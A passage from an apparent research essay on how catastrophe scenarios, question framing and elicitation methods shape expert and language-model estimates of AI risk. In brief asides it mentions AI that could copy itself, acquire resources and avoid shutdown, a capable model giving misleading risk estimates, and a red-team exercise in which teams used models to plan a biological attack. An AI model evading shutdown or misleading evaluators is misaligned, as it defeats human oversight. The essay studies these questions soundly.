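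The lower figure is not clearly better. If a risk of 1 in 15 million over 78 years stayed constant, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, whereas mammal species typically last about a million. Many respondents who gave such answers probably meant "very unlikely" and had no particular number in mind, in which case neither format measured a settled belief.

Nobody seems to have tested the much more important question of whether experts would show the same effect. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee writing in a personal capacity said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected tournament participants to be less susceptible, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that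 the effect could be a hundred times weaker in experts and still change their estimates enormously.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that respondents who answered 5% meant a much smaller probability. A researcher who believed the risk was one in a million and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many others answered 10% or more, and it would be strange if the people who answered around 5% were confused about the scale while those who gave higher answers were not. These are good reasons to take the median at face value, but they barely apply to the lowest answers. AI Impacts accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% might stand for small fractions of a percent.

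AI Impacts' remaining argument is weaker. The organization reasons that if examples of rare events lowered people's estimates, researchers who had thought more about advanced AI would give lower numbers, because they would have met more of these examples. Those researchers instead give similar or slightly higher numbers. But they have probably also read more catastrophe scenarios, which could have raised their estimates.

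### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute started a standing expert panel in 2025, and one of its first questions used much fuller descriptions. Panellists read three accounts of what AI could do by the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress, each combining many separate claims. In the slow scenario, AI can book a family holiday, resolve most customer complaints and do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, but there are no fully self-driving cars, and scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops cures for cancer.

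The probability that every claim in one of these scenarios comes true must be very small. But the question asked only which of the three scenarios would best match reality, so every possible future falls under one of them and there is no conjunction error in the strict sense. However, the institute at first announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, then listed that scenario's most dramatic achievements. A reader could easily think the experts saw a 23% chance of all those achievements happening together.

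*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) objects that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress. Someone who expected AI to stagnate had to choose it anyway, and seeing so much progress labelled "slow" might lead them to expect faster progress. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the panel report, replied that "best matching" covers futures slower than the slow scenario, and that some panellists thought that scenario had already come true. Later progress has undercut Bouchard's objection, at least on software, since by late 2026 AI models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

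The choice of options may still affect the answers. When Fischhoff and colleagues split one cause of car trouble into two, people gave that cause more weight overall. Splitting the slow scenario into "almost no progress" and "slow progress" might likewise raise its total probability, even though the two options would cover the same futures. Bouchard points out that researchers can't tell how much a question's wording matters from a single version of it. Murphy said that the panel was including its own tests of framing and would publish the results.

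A more basic criticism was that the survey collected predicted vote shares rather than probabilities. It asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario when looking back at the end of 2030. This let the institute reward accurate answers to a question that couldn't be settled objectively.

When panellists forecast what share of the panel will say in 2030 that AI progress was rapid, their answers equal the probability of rapid progress only under special assumptions, such as complete agreement among the panel. Suppose one panellist thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid, and that everyone will agree about it afterwards. She expects 23% of the votes, on average, to go to the rapid scenario. Another is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of his colleagues to call it rapid. He also answers 23%, although he thinks there is no chance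 of rapid progress.

Murphy defended presenting the answers as probabilities but agreed that the report should make the "best matching" condition clear. Bouchard records that the institute changed the wording in December 2025 after further criticism. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, and that this scenario would match only some of the claims.

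The correction matters for the 2026 panel's estimates of the probability of catastrophe, which were 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. Combining them into an overall estimate requires the probability of each scenario, and the predicted vote shares can't be used as those probabilities.

The difference between 10% and 2% need not reflect bias, since faster progress may well be more dangerous. But the panellists read a detailed description of the condition they were asked to assume, and the detail itself could also have affected their estimates. The institute could test this by giving half the panel the full description and the other half a short statement of the same level of progress. If the short version produced a clearly lower estimate, and both groups understood the condition in the same way, then some of the 10% would be due to the detail.

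### Testing scenarios on experts

There seems to be no published experiment that randomly assigned AI experts to read a catastrophe scenario or an argument about AI risk and then compared their estimates. The audience at the Harvard event with Soares gave estimates before and after an argument, but everyone heard it, so there was no control group.

Grace and colleagues report a median of 9% on the extinction questions for researchers who had given AI risk "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought, and 5% for those who had given it little. Thinking about AI risk may raise estimates, or people who are already worried may think about it more. The paper also reports that 71% of the first group and 34% of the second gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. This much larger difference is hard to believe, because the paper puts the first group's median on that question at 5%, and the median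 would have to be above 10% if 71% of them had answered above 10%.

The 2023 survey included a small randomised test that resembled unpacking. In the test, 1,329 people said how much society should prioritise AI safety research. All of them saw four examples of such research, and half also saw a fifth, about bias in AI systems. The extra example made no detectable difference to their answers. This fits the finding by Sloman and colleagues that typical examples leave judgments unchanged, although the survey question was about priorities, not probabilities.

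The same survey may already contain a rough version of the missing experiment. About half of the respondents, chosen at random, rated how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved, including a catastrophe caused by a powerful system with the wrong goals and dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses. AI Impacts says the extinction questions came at the end of the survey, so analysts could compare the extinction estimates of people who had rated the scenarios with those of people who hadn't. With about 1,300 people in each group and the usual spread of answers, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.6-point difference in the mean. The paper doesn't report this comparison, but the anonymised answers are public.

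The result would need careful interpretation because the scenarios were only about a line long and most described problems such as misinformation and inequality. The other respondents answered different questions at that stage, some of which were also about what future AI might do. A similar comparison could test the effect of an argument rather than a story. It would use the respondents who read a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI would carry out people's literal requests instead of their real wishes.

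An experiment on how scenarios affect probability estimates would need at least three groups. The first would give an estimate without reading anything, the second would first read a plain list of claims about how AI could cause a catastrophe, and the third would first read a story containing the same claims, dates and figures. Any difference between the second and third groups' estimates would come from the narrative form. A difference between the first and second groups' estimates would be harder to interpret, because people could have learned something from the list.

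The main obstacle is how widely experts disagree. Answers to the general extinction question in 2023 had a standard deviation of 23 points. With that spread, a study comparing two groups would need about 920 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. A study with three groups would need nearly 2,800 people, about as many as took the whole 2023 survey. AI Impacts contacted around 20,000 researchers to get that many responses.

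Even that would miss some of the most important changes. Suppose a story moved half of its readers from 1% to 3% and had no effect on the others. The odds given by the first half would roughly triple, but the group's mean would rise by only one point, and detecting that rise would take about 8,300 people per group. Analysing odds instead of percentage points would help, as long as respondents could enter values well below 1%. The analysts would also have to decide how to treat zeros, which are common. According to Grace, a quarter of respondents in 2022 gave extremely bad outcomes no chance. Every group would have to use the same answer format, since changing the format might have a larger effect than the story.

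Comparing each expert's new estimate with an earlier one would reduce the required sample size much further. If the two estimates had a correlation of 0.9 without any intervention, about 175 people per group would be enough to detect a three-point difference. Experts who answer twice in one sitting may repeat their first answer, so the first estimate should come from weeks earlier. A standing panel would suit this design because its members already give forecasts repeatedly.

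An experiment's result would also depend on which experts take part. Only about 10% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so most AI researchers have probably spent much less time with catastrophe scenarios than AI safety specialists have. An experiment is therefore more likely to find that a scenario changes the estimates of these researchers than those of specialists. To learn whether the result applies to specialists, the experiment would have to include enough of them to analyse separately and use a scenario they hadn't already read.

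## Expert panels that exchange reasons before estimating

Members of expert panels usually have to write down their reasons, read each other's, and then estimate again, whereas survey respondents can give a probability without explaining it. If explaining how a catastrophe could happen makes it seem more likely, a careful panel could produce a more inflated estimate than a quick survey. But most panels collect private estimates before the discussion, so researchers can see how much exchanging reasons changed them.

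### When panels ask for reasons

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes its steps. Experts read the same briefing, and each privately gives a probability with a written rationale. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, including the reasons behind unusual answers. The experts then revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle, which typically takes three or four months.

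IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a modified version of the Delphi method. Experts estimate privately, discuss their differences, and estimate privately again. An analyst averages the answers. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts also start with private estimates, but after discussing them they agree on one set of probabilities that an impartial observer might hold after listening to them. Falconer and colleagues note that SHELF's software immediately draws the curve implied by an expert's answers, which helps the expert notice an answer they didn't mean.

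In Roger Cooke's classical model, the analyst tests experts by asking them to give ranges for quantities in their field whose true values the analyst knows but they don't. Experts whose ranges are both accurate and narrow get more weight in the final estimate.

| Procedure | Private estimate before discussion | When experts give reasons | Scores experts on known quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Yes | With the first estimate; a facilitator then shares them anonymously | Not usually |
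| IDEA | Yes | With the first estimate, then in discussion | Sometimes |
| SHELF | Yes | Mainly in discussion, after the private judgments | No |
| Cooke's classical model | Yes, and often the only estimate | With the answers; experts need not exchange them | Yes |

The private estimate protects experts from pressure to agree, but not from the influence of a scenario in the briefing, which they have already read. In Delphi and IDEA, they also write their reasons at about the same time as their first number. This task differs somewhat from the one that produced the explanation effect, because panel members explain what they already believe, whereas Carroll told students which election winner to imagine. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance will mostly write about why it won't happen, so writing reasons might push low estimates lower and high estimates higher. Organisers could test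 this by asking a random half of a panel for their number before their reasons.

Discussion also narrows the range of answers, whether or not they become more accurate. In a human panel on ransomware that Lorenz and Fritz analysed, a measure of disagreement fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds. If panel members have all read the same scenarios, they may make the same error, and their agreement will make the resulting estimate look more reliable.

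Scoring experts on known quantities can expose some errors. Falconer and colleagues report that when experts gave ranges they were 95% sure of, as few as 65% of those ranges contained the true value. Cooke's method would give such experts less weight, but it would not detect inflated estimates that occur only for very rare risks.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, combined private estimates with months of argument. Participants first forecast alone, then refined their forecasts and written reasons in teams. Hadshar gives the final medians from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

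| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% of humans die within five years) | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction (population below 5,000) | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The organisers wanted good arguments as well as good forecasts. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. Some exchanges were unproductive, such as when experts cited the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord and superforecasters replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. Others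 were more productive, usually when someone pointed out a specific fact that a teammate had forgotten.

Karger called the overall effect of persuasion "largely a wash". In the private first stage, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. By the end, the medians had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

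Both groups lowered their estimates after months of explaining and reading about possible catastrophes, whereas a strong explanation effect should have raised them. But they had also read many arguments that catastrophe was unlikely, and the study had no comparison group that just waited four months. Karger suggested that news about growing attention to AI safety might have reassured the experts. He also warned against relying on the statistical significance of the change, because participants who talk to each other don't give independent answers.

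In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on long-range questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were about the long-range risk. This pattern fits Koehler's account, in which people who assume a hypothesis readily find support for it. But the pattern doesn't prove bias, because someone with good reasons to expect the danger only after 2030 would also give moderate short-range forecasts and high long-range ones.

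Since nobody can pay forecasters for being right about 2100, the tournament rewarded them for predicting what the other participants would say. The AI experts who did this best gave a median extinction probability of 0.24%, against 3% for AI experts overall. But there were only five of them, and understanding one's colleagues is a different skill from predicting the future. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that participants in any repeat would already know the published medians and could earn the reward by staying close to them.

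### What the accuracy check found

The Forecasting Research Institute found in its 2025 check that experts, judged on questions in their own fields, and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall, although the experts underestimated AI progress less. Individual participants did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, but they are poor guides to sudden change. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But participants also overestimated some technologies. Their median forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 were at least 30 times too high.

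The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation, which is a good reason to prefer panels to single experts on ordinary questions. But a median cancels errors in opposite directions, so if most of the panel overestimated a probability, the median would be too high as well.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and much closer contact. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes this adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree. It included 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were specialists, and 11 concerned participants, all specialists. The project found the concerned participants through staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community, many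 of whose members work on catastrophic risks.

For eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Together they looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's minds about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Most of the answers were due by 2030.

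| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Many participants said they changed their estimates for reasons other than the arguments made during the project. Some movement towards the middle was also likely without persuasion, because people chosen for their extreme answers tend to answer less extremely the next time. Misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

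One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics, but they said this finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, though they gave it about a 1% chance. The institute calculated that resolving one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average, because the sceptics thought the most alarming results so unlikely.

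The two sides were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics estimated a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, of a set of severe outcomes within the next thousand years, which included extinction and large falls in population and well-being. The sceptics expected that around 2450 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the concerned group expected this around 2045. So the sceptics' low estimates for this century don't seem to come from an inability to imagine AI causing a disaster.

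### Why so little changed

Stories and explanations may have little effect on people with settled views. In the experiments by Garcia Jimenez and colleagues, repeatedly imagining an event raised people's belief in it only when they were unsure whether it would happen. The adversarial collaboration's organisers chose participants for their strong opinions about AI risk.

Alternatively, the effect may have levelled off years before the project among the concerned specialists, many of whom had probably long been discussing catastrophe scenarios. The small changes during the project would then be weak evidence of how much of their 25% estimate came from those scenarios.

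The sceptics offer a slightly better test, because generalist forecasters had probably spent less time on these scenarios. After a median of 80 hours of work on the subject, their estimate rose by only a fifth. This is weak evidence against a large effect on experienced forecasters, because the sceptics also spent much of the time explaining why catastrophe was unlikely, and the two kinds of explanation could have cancelled out.

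Researchers could help separate these possibilities by recruiting people about to start work in AI safety, recording their estimates, and following them through their first year of reading. Rising estimates would show that the change comes early, although they would also learn a great deal in that year. The institute lists the role of different "stories" about AI development as a question for future research.

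### Starting from a base rate

A common remedy for persuasive stories is to estimate the probability before hearing them. A forecaster starts from the base rate in similar past cases and adjusts it only for specific evidence. For example, if 10 of 200 comparable disputes ended with a country leaving an international agreement, the forecaster starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If new evidence is twice as likely when a country is about to leave as when it isn't, the odds become 2 to 19, or about 9.5%.

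This makes inflation easier to see, because each change from the starting number needs a reason strong enough to justify its size. Someone who moves from 0.1% to 20% for AI catastrophe has multiplied the odds by about 250. If their only reason is one gripping scenario, that scenario would have to contain very strong evidence.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that there is no suitable set of past cases for estimating the probability of AI extinction. No event has a perfect set, and the essay accepts that suitability is a matter of degree. It estimates that choosing different past drivers might change a car insurer's figure by 20%, but for AI the choice of cases rests on the analyst's intuition and could change the probability enormously.

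In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the arrival of a more intelligent species, when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they lead to very different initial estimates. Comparing AI to the arrival of humans also means picturing it as a rival species, so choosing that base rate already involves imagining a scenario.

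Philip Tetlock, whom the essay quotes, has argued that events that look unique can still be compared with past ones. Greece leaving the euro would have been unprecedented, but a forecaster could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced changes of currency. He argues that even the collapse of the Soviet Union can be treated this way. According to the essay, such events are still far less unusual than extinction caused by AI, and this seems right. People can also only look back on a history in which humans survived, however high the risk was, so our survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

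Forecasters don't have to choose a single comparison. If several reasonable comparisons give starting probabilities from 0.1% to 10%, that range shows how much the final estimate depends on the choice of comparison. Karger makes a similar suggestion about the tournament's results. Anyone using the forecasts should check whether they would make the same decision at 0.3% and at 3%, and be less confident in it if they wouldn't.

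Karger also argues that people making AI policy already rely on probabilities, usually without stating them, and that published figures at least give others something to dispute. The essay responds that governments must justify costly rules to the people who bear the costs, and a guess cannot do that. These positions are compatible if the base rate is treated as a record of someone's reasoning, not a measurement of the risk. Using a base rate for that purpose would still be worth trying, as long as organisers remember that a low starting number can also lower people's answers, as examples of rare events did in studies of the public.

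### Risk models built on expert estimates

Some researchers now use panels to estimate the parts of a scenario and then calculate the total risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts from a scenario that specifies an attacker, a target and a method. Analysts estimate the risk without AI, and experts using the IDEA procedure then judge how AI at different levels of ability would change it. A computer then draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total harm. Murray and colleagues have tested this approach mainly on cyberattacks but intend it to also cover loss of control over AI.

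Estimating the risk without AI first gives experts a base rate where records exist, as they do for many kinds of cyberattack, but there are no such records for loss of control. The experts also have to read the scenario before estimating its parts, even if someone else wrote it. Any resulting inflation in their estimates could compound, because the model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success, and the damage from each successful attack. If the scenario raised each of these four estimates by 20%, the total would roughly double.

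These totals can also be too low, because a model covers only the scenarios its builders chose. At a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), experts suggested that many current models may therefore give only a lower bound on risk. Overestimated steps raise the total and missing scenarios lower it, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Jackson and colleagues add that nobody can check such a model against the catastrophes it describes, because none has happened.

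Panels that follow these procedures can also disagree a great deal with each other. Lorenz and Fritz describe an earlier study in which two groups of cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that someone with AI help would succeed in creating malware. The groups' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points across five versions of the question.

### Language models as stand-in experts

Experts who understand both AI and a particular danger are scarce and expensive, so some researchers use language models instead. Lorenz and Fritz gave five copies of a model different professional roles, such as malware analyst or intelligence analyst. Each copy made an estimate with a written rationale, another copy summarised the answers, and the panel estimated again.

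To check accuracy, the researchers asked the models to predict how well AI systems had scored on cybersecurity tests. Predictions from the two leading models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98. On the malware questions, GPT-5.1's answers were within 5 points of one human panel's on average, closer than the two human panels were to each other. But for sea-level rise in 2050 under high warming, both models' medians were roughly half the human experts'.

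Estimates from five copies of one model are not independent. In the ransomware study, copies with different roles differed by 2.4 points on average at first and by only 0.5 after seeing the summary. Different models given the same role still differed by 4.4 points. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the disagreement in the first round and between models, rather than by how closely a panel agrees at the end.

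Jackson and colleagues raise the more basic worry that the models making the estimates are the same kind of system as those being assessed. A capable model might even have reasons to give a misleading answer. Language models have also learned from text that probably includes most of the well-known stories about AI catastrophe, so using them would not remove the influence of those stories.

Language models do have one great advantage for studying the explanation effect. A researcher can erase the conversation and ask again, so the same model can estimate a risk both with and without first explaining it, which is impossible with a person. No published experiment seems to have done this for AI catastrophe, but two studies come close.

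Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, asked people and 17 language models to rate the plausibility of answers to everyday questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to the radio in private. The scale ran from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Some ratings followed a short argument for the answer, against it, or both. The arguments described circumstances that might make the answer true or false but, in principle, gave no new evidence about the situation. The table shows how average ratings of incorrect answers, which usually started low, changed on two sets of questions:

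| Who rated the answers | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.47, +0.45 | −0.49, −0.45 | +0.05, −0.17 |
| OpenAI models | +0.88, +1.03 | −0.74, −0.76 | +0.16, +0.25 |
| Other models | +0.82, +0.92 | −0.45, −0.47 | +0.22, +0.30 |

An argument for an unlikely answer raised the models' ratings about twice as much as people's. Even when the models saw arguments on both sides, their average ratings rose. This is a concern if models are used to estimate rare events after a balanced discussion. But the models read arguments written by GPT-4o, one of the 17 models, so the study doesn't show what happens when a model writes its own explanation before answering. The ratings were also of everyday plausibility, which is very different from the probability of a catastrophe.

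*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) asked models to explain their own answers, but those answers were choices between risky options, not probabilities. Explanations changed the choices of ordinary conversational models. Four of the seven models trained to reason before answering made much the same choices with or without an explanation, perhaps because explaining added little to the reasoning they had already done.

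The missing experiment would cost little to run. Researchers could ask a language model for the probability of AI catastrophe thousands of times in fresh conversations, with a random half of the requests asking it to explain first how the catastrophe could happen. They would need to include models that don't reason before answering, since models that do may produce an explanation in both halves. If explaining first raised the estimates, that would be a good reason to change how risk models use them. It would be much weaker evidence about human experts, who may be harder to sway than language models, as people were in Palta and colleagues' experiment.

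## Writing catastrophe scenarios and estimating their probability

Someone has to write a scenario before a panel can estimate the probability of its parts. Writers can discover dangers that nobody had considered, but their vivid descriptions can also lead people to overestimate a danger. Whether a scenario improves an estimate depends heavily on who makes the estimate and exactly what they estimate.

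### Red teams and published stories

Before releasing a model, AI developers use red teams, which play the part of attackers, to look for ways it could help someone cause serious harm. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams of researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to what the teams could achieve. That result applies to the models of the time, and today's are far more capable. Even repeating the exercise with current models would only show what a group could do once it had decided to try, and a probability estimate also needs to cover how many groups will try.

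Risk analysts write scenarios as the first stage of a risk model. Jackson and colleagues complain that scenario writing and statistical estimation are often separate projects. The statisticians then estimate whatever they have data for, and the scenario writers produce stories without probabilities.

Other scenarios are meant for a wide audience. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025. It tells a story, with specific dates, of how AI comes to surpass humans, with one ending in which AI wipes out humanity and another in which people keep control. A story with so many dates and events has almost no chance of coming true in full, however likely its ending may be.

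Two of Eli Lifland's co-authors on *AI 2027*, Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo, have tested their forecasting on nearer events. Lifland's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a survey in which 413 people forecast AI's progress during 2025, including benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion. Larsen came 16th and Kokotajlo 41st, though Kokotajlo was eighth among the 138 people who forecast before OpenAI's o3 model appeared. Both did worst on the RE-Bench benchmark, where they expected faster progress than occurred. The median forecaster was about right on benchmarks overall and underestimated revenue growth.

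These results are good, although Lifland lists only staff who agreed to show their names. But they provide very little evidence about the story's ending. Forecasters who expected machines to beat humans at every cognitive task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so accuracy over one year doesn't show who is right about the dates, let alone about catastrophe. Likewise, if progress falls behind a scenario's dates, the schedule was wrong, but the ending becomes less likely only if the extra time helps people avoid it.

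### Scenario planning and confidence

Businesses and government agencies have used scenarios for long-range planning since the mid-20th century. Planners usually write several contrasting accounts of the future and ask how a decision would turn out in each. Supporters of the method hope it makes people less sure of any single forecast.

Early experiments had conflicting results. In 1993 Schoemaker reported that MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after using scenarios. He thought the method used one bias to counter another. People find detailed stories too believable, so several stories about different futures can loosen their attachment to one forecast.

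Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 people zero, one or two scenarios, then asked them for forecasts covering the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest that the results conflict because Schoemaker had no comparison group and because his students knew more about what they were forecasting. The results may also be compatible, because the range someone gives is different from how confident they feel. Kuhn and Sniezek found that the number and type of scenarios affected the uncertainty people expressed, even though more scenarios did not reduce their confidence.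 Someone who has read several AI scenarios could likewise give a wide range of probabilities and feel very sure of it.

Phadnis and colleagues then tested working experts, which few researchers in this field have done. They ran workshops for US transport agencies that were choosing investments such as roads, ports and railways for the next 30 years. Executives, planners and consultants first said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert one of three or four scenarios to read and discuss. The experts answered again afterwards, and once more after hearing about all the scenarios.

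At a workshop for an ocean port, 288 of 404 judgments changed after the single scenario. The direction depended on how the investment fared in the story that the expert happened to get:

| How the group rated the investment in its scenario | Judgments that changed | Share that became more favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 62 | 63% |
| Neither useful nor wasteful | 156 | 48% |
| Wasteful | 70 | 31% |

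Experts were randomly assigned a scenario to read, so the assignment was no evidence about which future was coming. An expert could still learn from the story, for instance by realising that a port would be valuable if trade grew. But an expert who gave that possibility its proper weight would change their judgment much less than one who treated the assigned future as the likely one, and the experiment can't show which they did. The ratings came from the same groups whose judgments changed, so persuasion among colleagues may also explain some of the pattern.

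After the experts had heard about every scenario, their average confidence was 0.814, compared with 0.811 at the start. The average barely moved because increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, but 69% of the individual judgments had changed. Without a control group, we can't tell how many answers would have changed anyway when people filled in the same questionnaire a few days later.

Experts who began completely certain changed only 37% of their judgments after one scenario, about half the overall rate. Garcia Jimenez and colleagues similarly found that repeated imagining affects beliefs mainly when people are unsure. Phadnis and colleagues point out that the lower rate may partly be an artefact of the scale, since people at the top of it can't become more certain.

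In Philip Tetlock's exercise on the break-up of Canada, among the open-minded experts he called foxes, those who specialised in the subject were the most prone to raise their estimates, according to the blog post *Mind Wide Open*. Specialists may find a story easier to believe because they know enough to fill in its gaps.

In the experiments in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people made more extreme forecasts from a best-case or worst-case scenario, and were more confident in them, when they had also seen the opposite scenario. They were forecasting what would happen within one imagined future, so the result doesn't show that a second scenario makes the first seem more likely. But it does mean that showing people a hopeful AI scenario beside a grim one could make their forecasts from the grim one more pessimistic.

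### Training forecasters to use scenarios

There is some direct evidence that scenarios can make forecasts more accurate. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to receive scenario training, probability training or neither. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to think of new futures and consider more possibilities, and probability training taught them to start from comparable past cases and average several estimates.

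The table shows average Brier scores from the first year for questions that stayed open at least a month. The score measures the squared gap between forecasts and outcomes and ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

| Forecasters | When they forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
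| Working alone | First week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Working alone | Last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| In teams | First week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In teams | Last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Overall, people given scenario training forecast more accurately than those given no training, and people given probability training did better than both. So teaching people to imagine more futures doesn't have to make their forecasts worse. But the scenario course also warned against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, and those warnings may account for most of the improvement. The questions also closed after about three months on average, so forecasters could follow the news and correct themselves, which nobody can do for a catastrophe in 2100.

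### The trouble with detailed storylines

Energy analysts argued about the use of scenarios before AI researchers did. Long-range projections of energy use and carbon emissions often rest on a handful of detailed storylines about politics, population and technology, usually without probabilities. Granger Morgan and David Keith argued in 2008 that this practice makes people overconfident, because each added detail makes a storyline seem more probable and other routes to the same outcome harder to imagine. As a result, users underestimate how widely the future could vary.

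The second half of their criticism implies that a gripping story could lower an estimate of catastrophe. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive routes to an AI catastrophe, each with a 1% chance, for a total of 10%. Someone who reads a vivid scenario about one route might raise their estimate for it to 3% but neglect the other nine and give them only 4% combined. Their total would fall to 7%, even though their estimate for the route in the story tripled. Listing more routes can counteract this, but it brings the complications of unpacking.

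Leaving out the probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because readers will supply their own. Adding numbers to every step doesn't solve it either. Participants in a workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that very detailed risk models are worth building when data are scarce, because the detail can give a false sense of accuracy. In such models, a small change in a poorly supported assumption can produce a large change in the result.

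### Harms nobody has imagined

The strongest argument for writing more scenarios is that people can't estimate the probability of a harm they have never thought of. Drug regulators usually know which harms to look for. They may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and roughly how serious it is. Carpenter and colleagues argue that AI is different because some of its possible harms have never happened and no one has thought of them. They warn against what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst thing on record.

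Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that they have only imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. Each new scenario moves one event from the unimagined group to the imagined one, where someone can estimate it. An analyst who relies on past events leaves out most of the imagined group. The resulting error in the expected loss is:

bias = (π − 1) × λ × ξ

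λ is how many such events to expect per year, ξ is the average loss from each, and π is the share of the imagined risk that the analyst includes anyway. Since π lies between 0 and 1, the bias is negative unless the analyst includes all of the risk. Suppose underwriters expect an imagined kind of disaster once a century, with a loss of $50 billion. Its expected loss is 0.01 × $50 billion, or $500 million a year. An analyst who includes a fifth of it counts $100 million, so the bias is −$400 million. With several kinds of disaster, the total bias is the sum of the biases for each kind.

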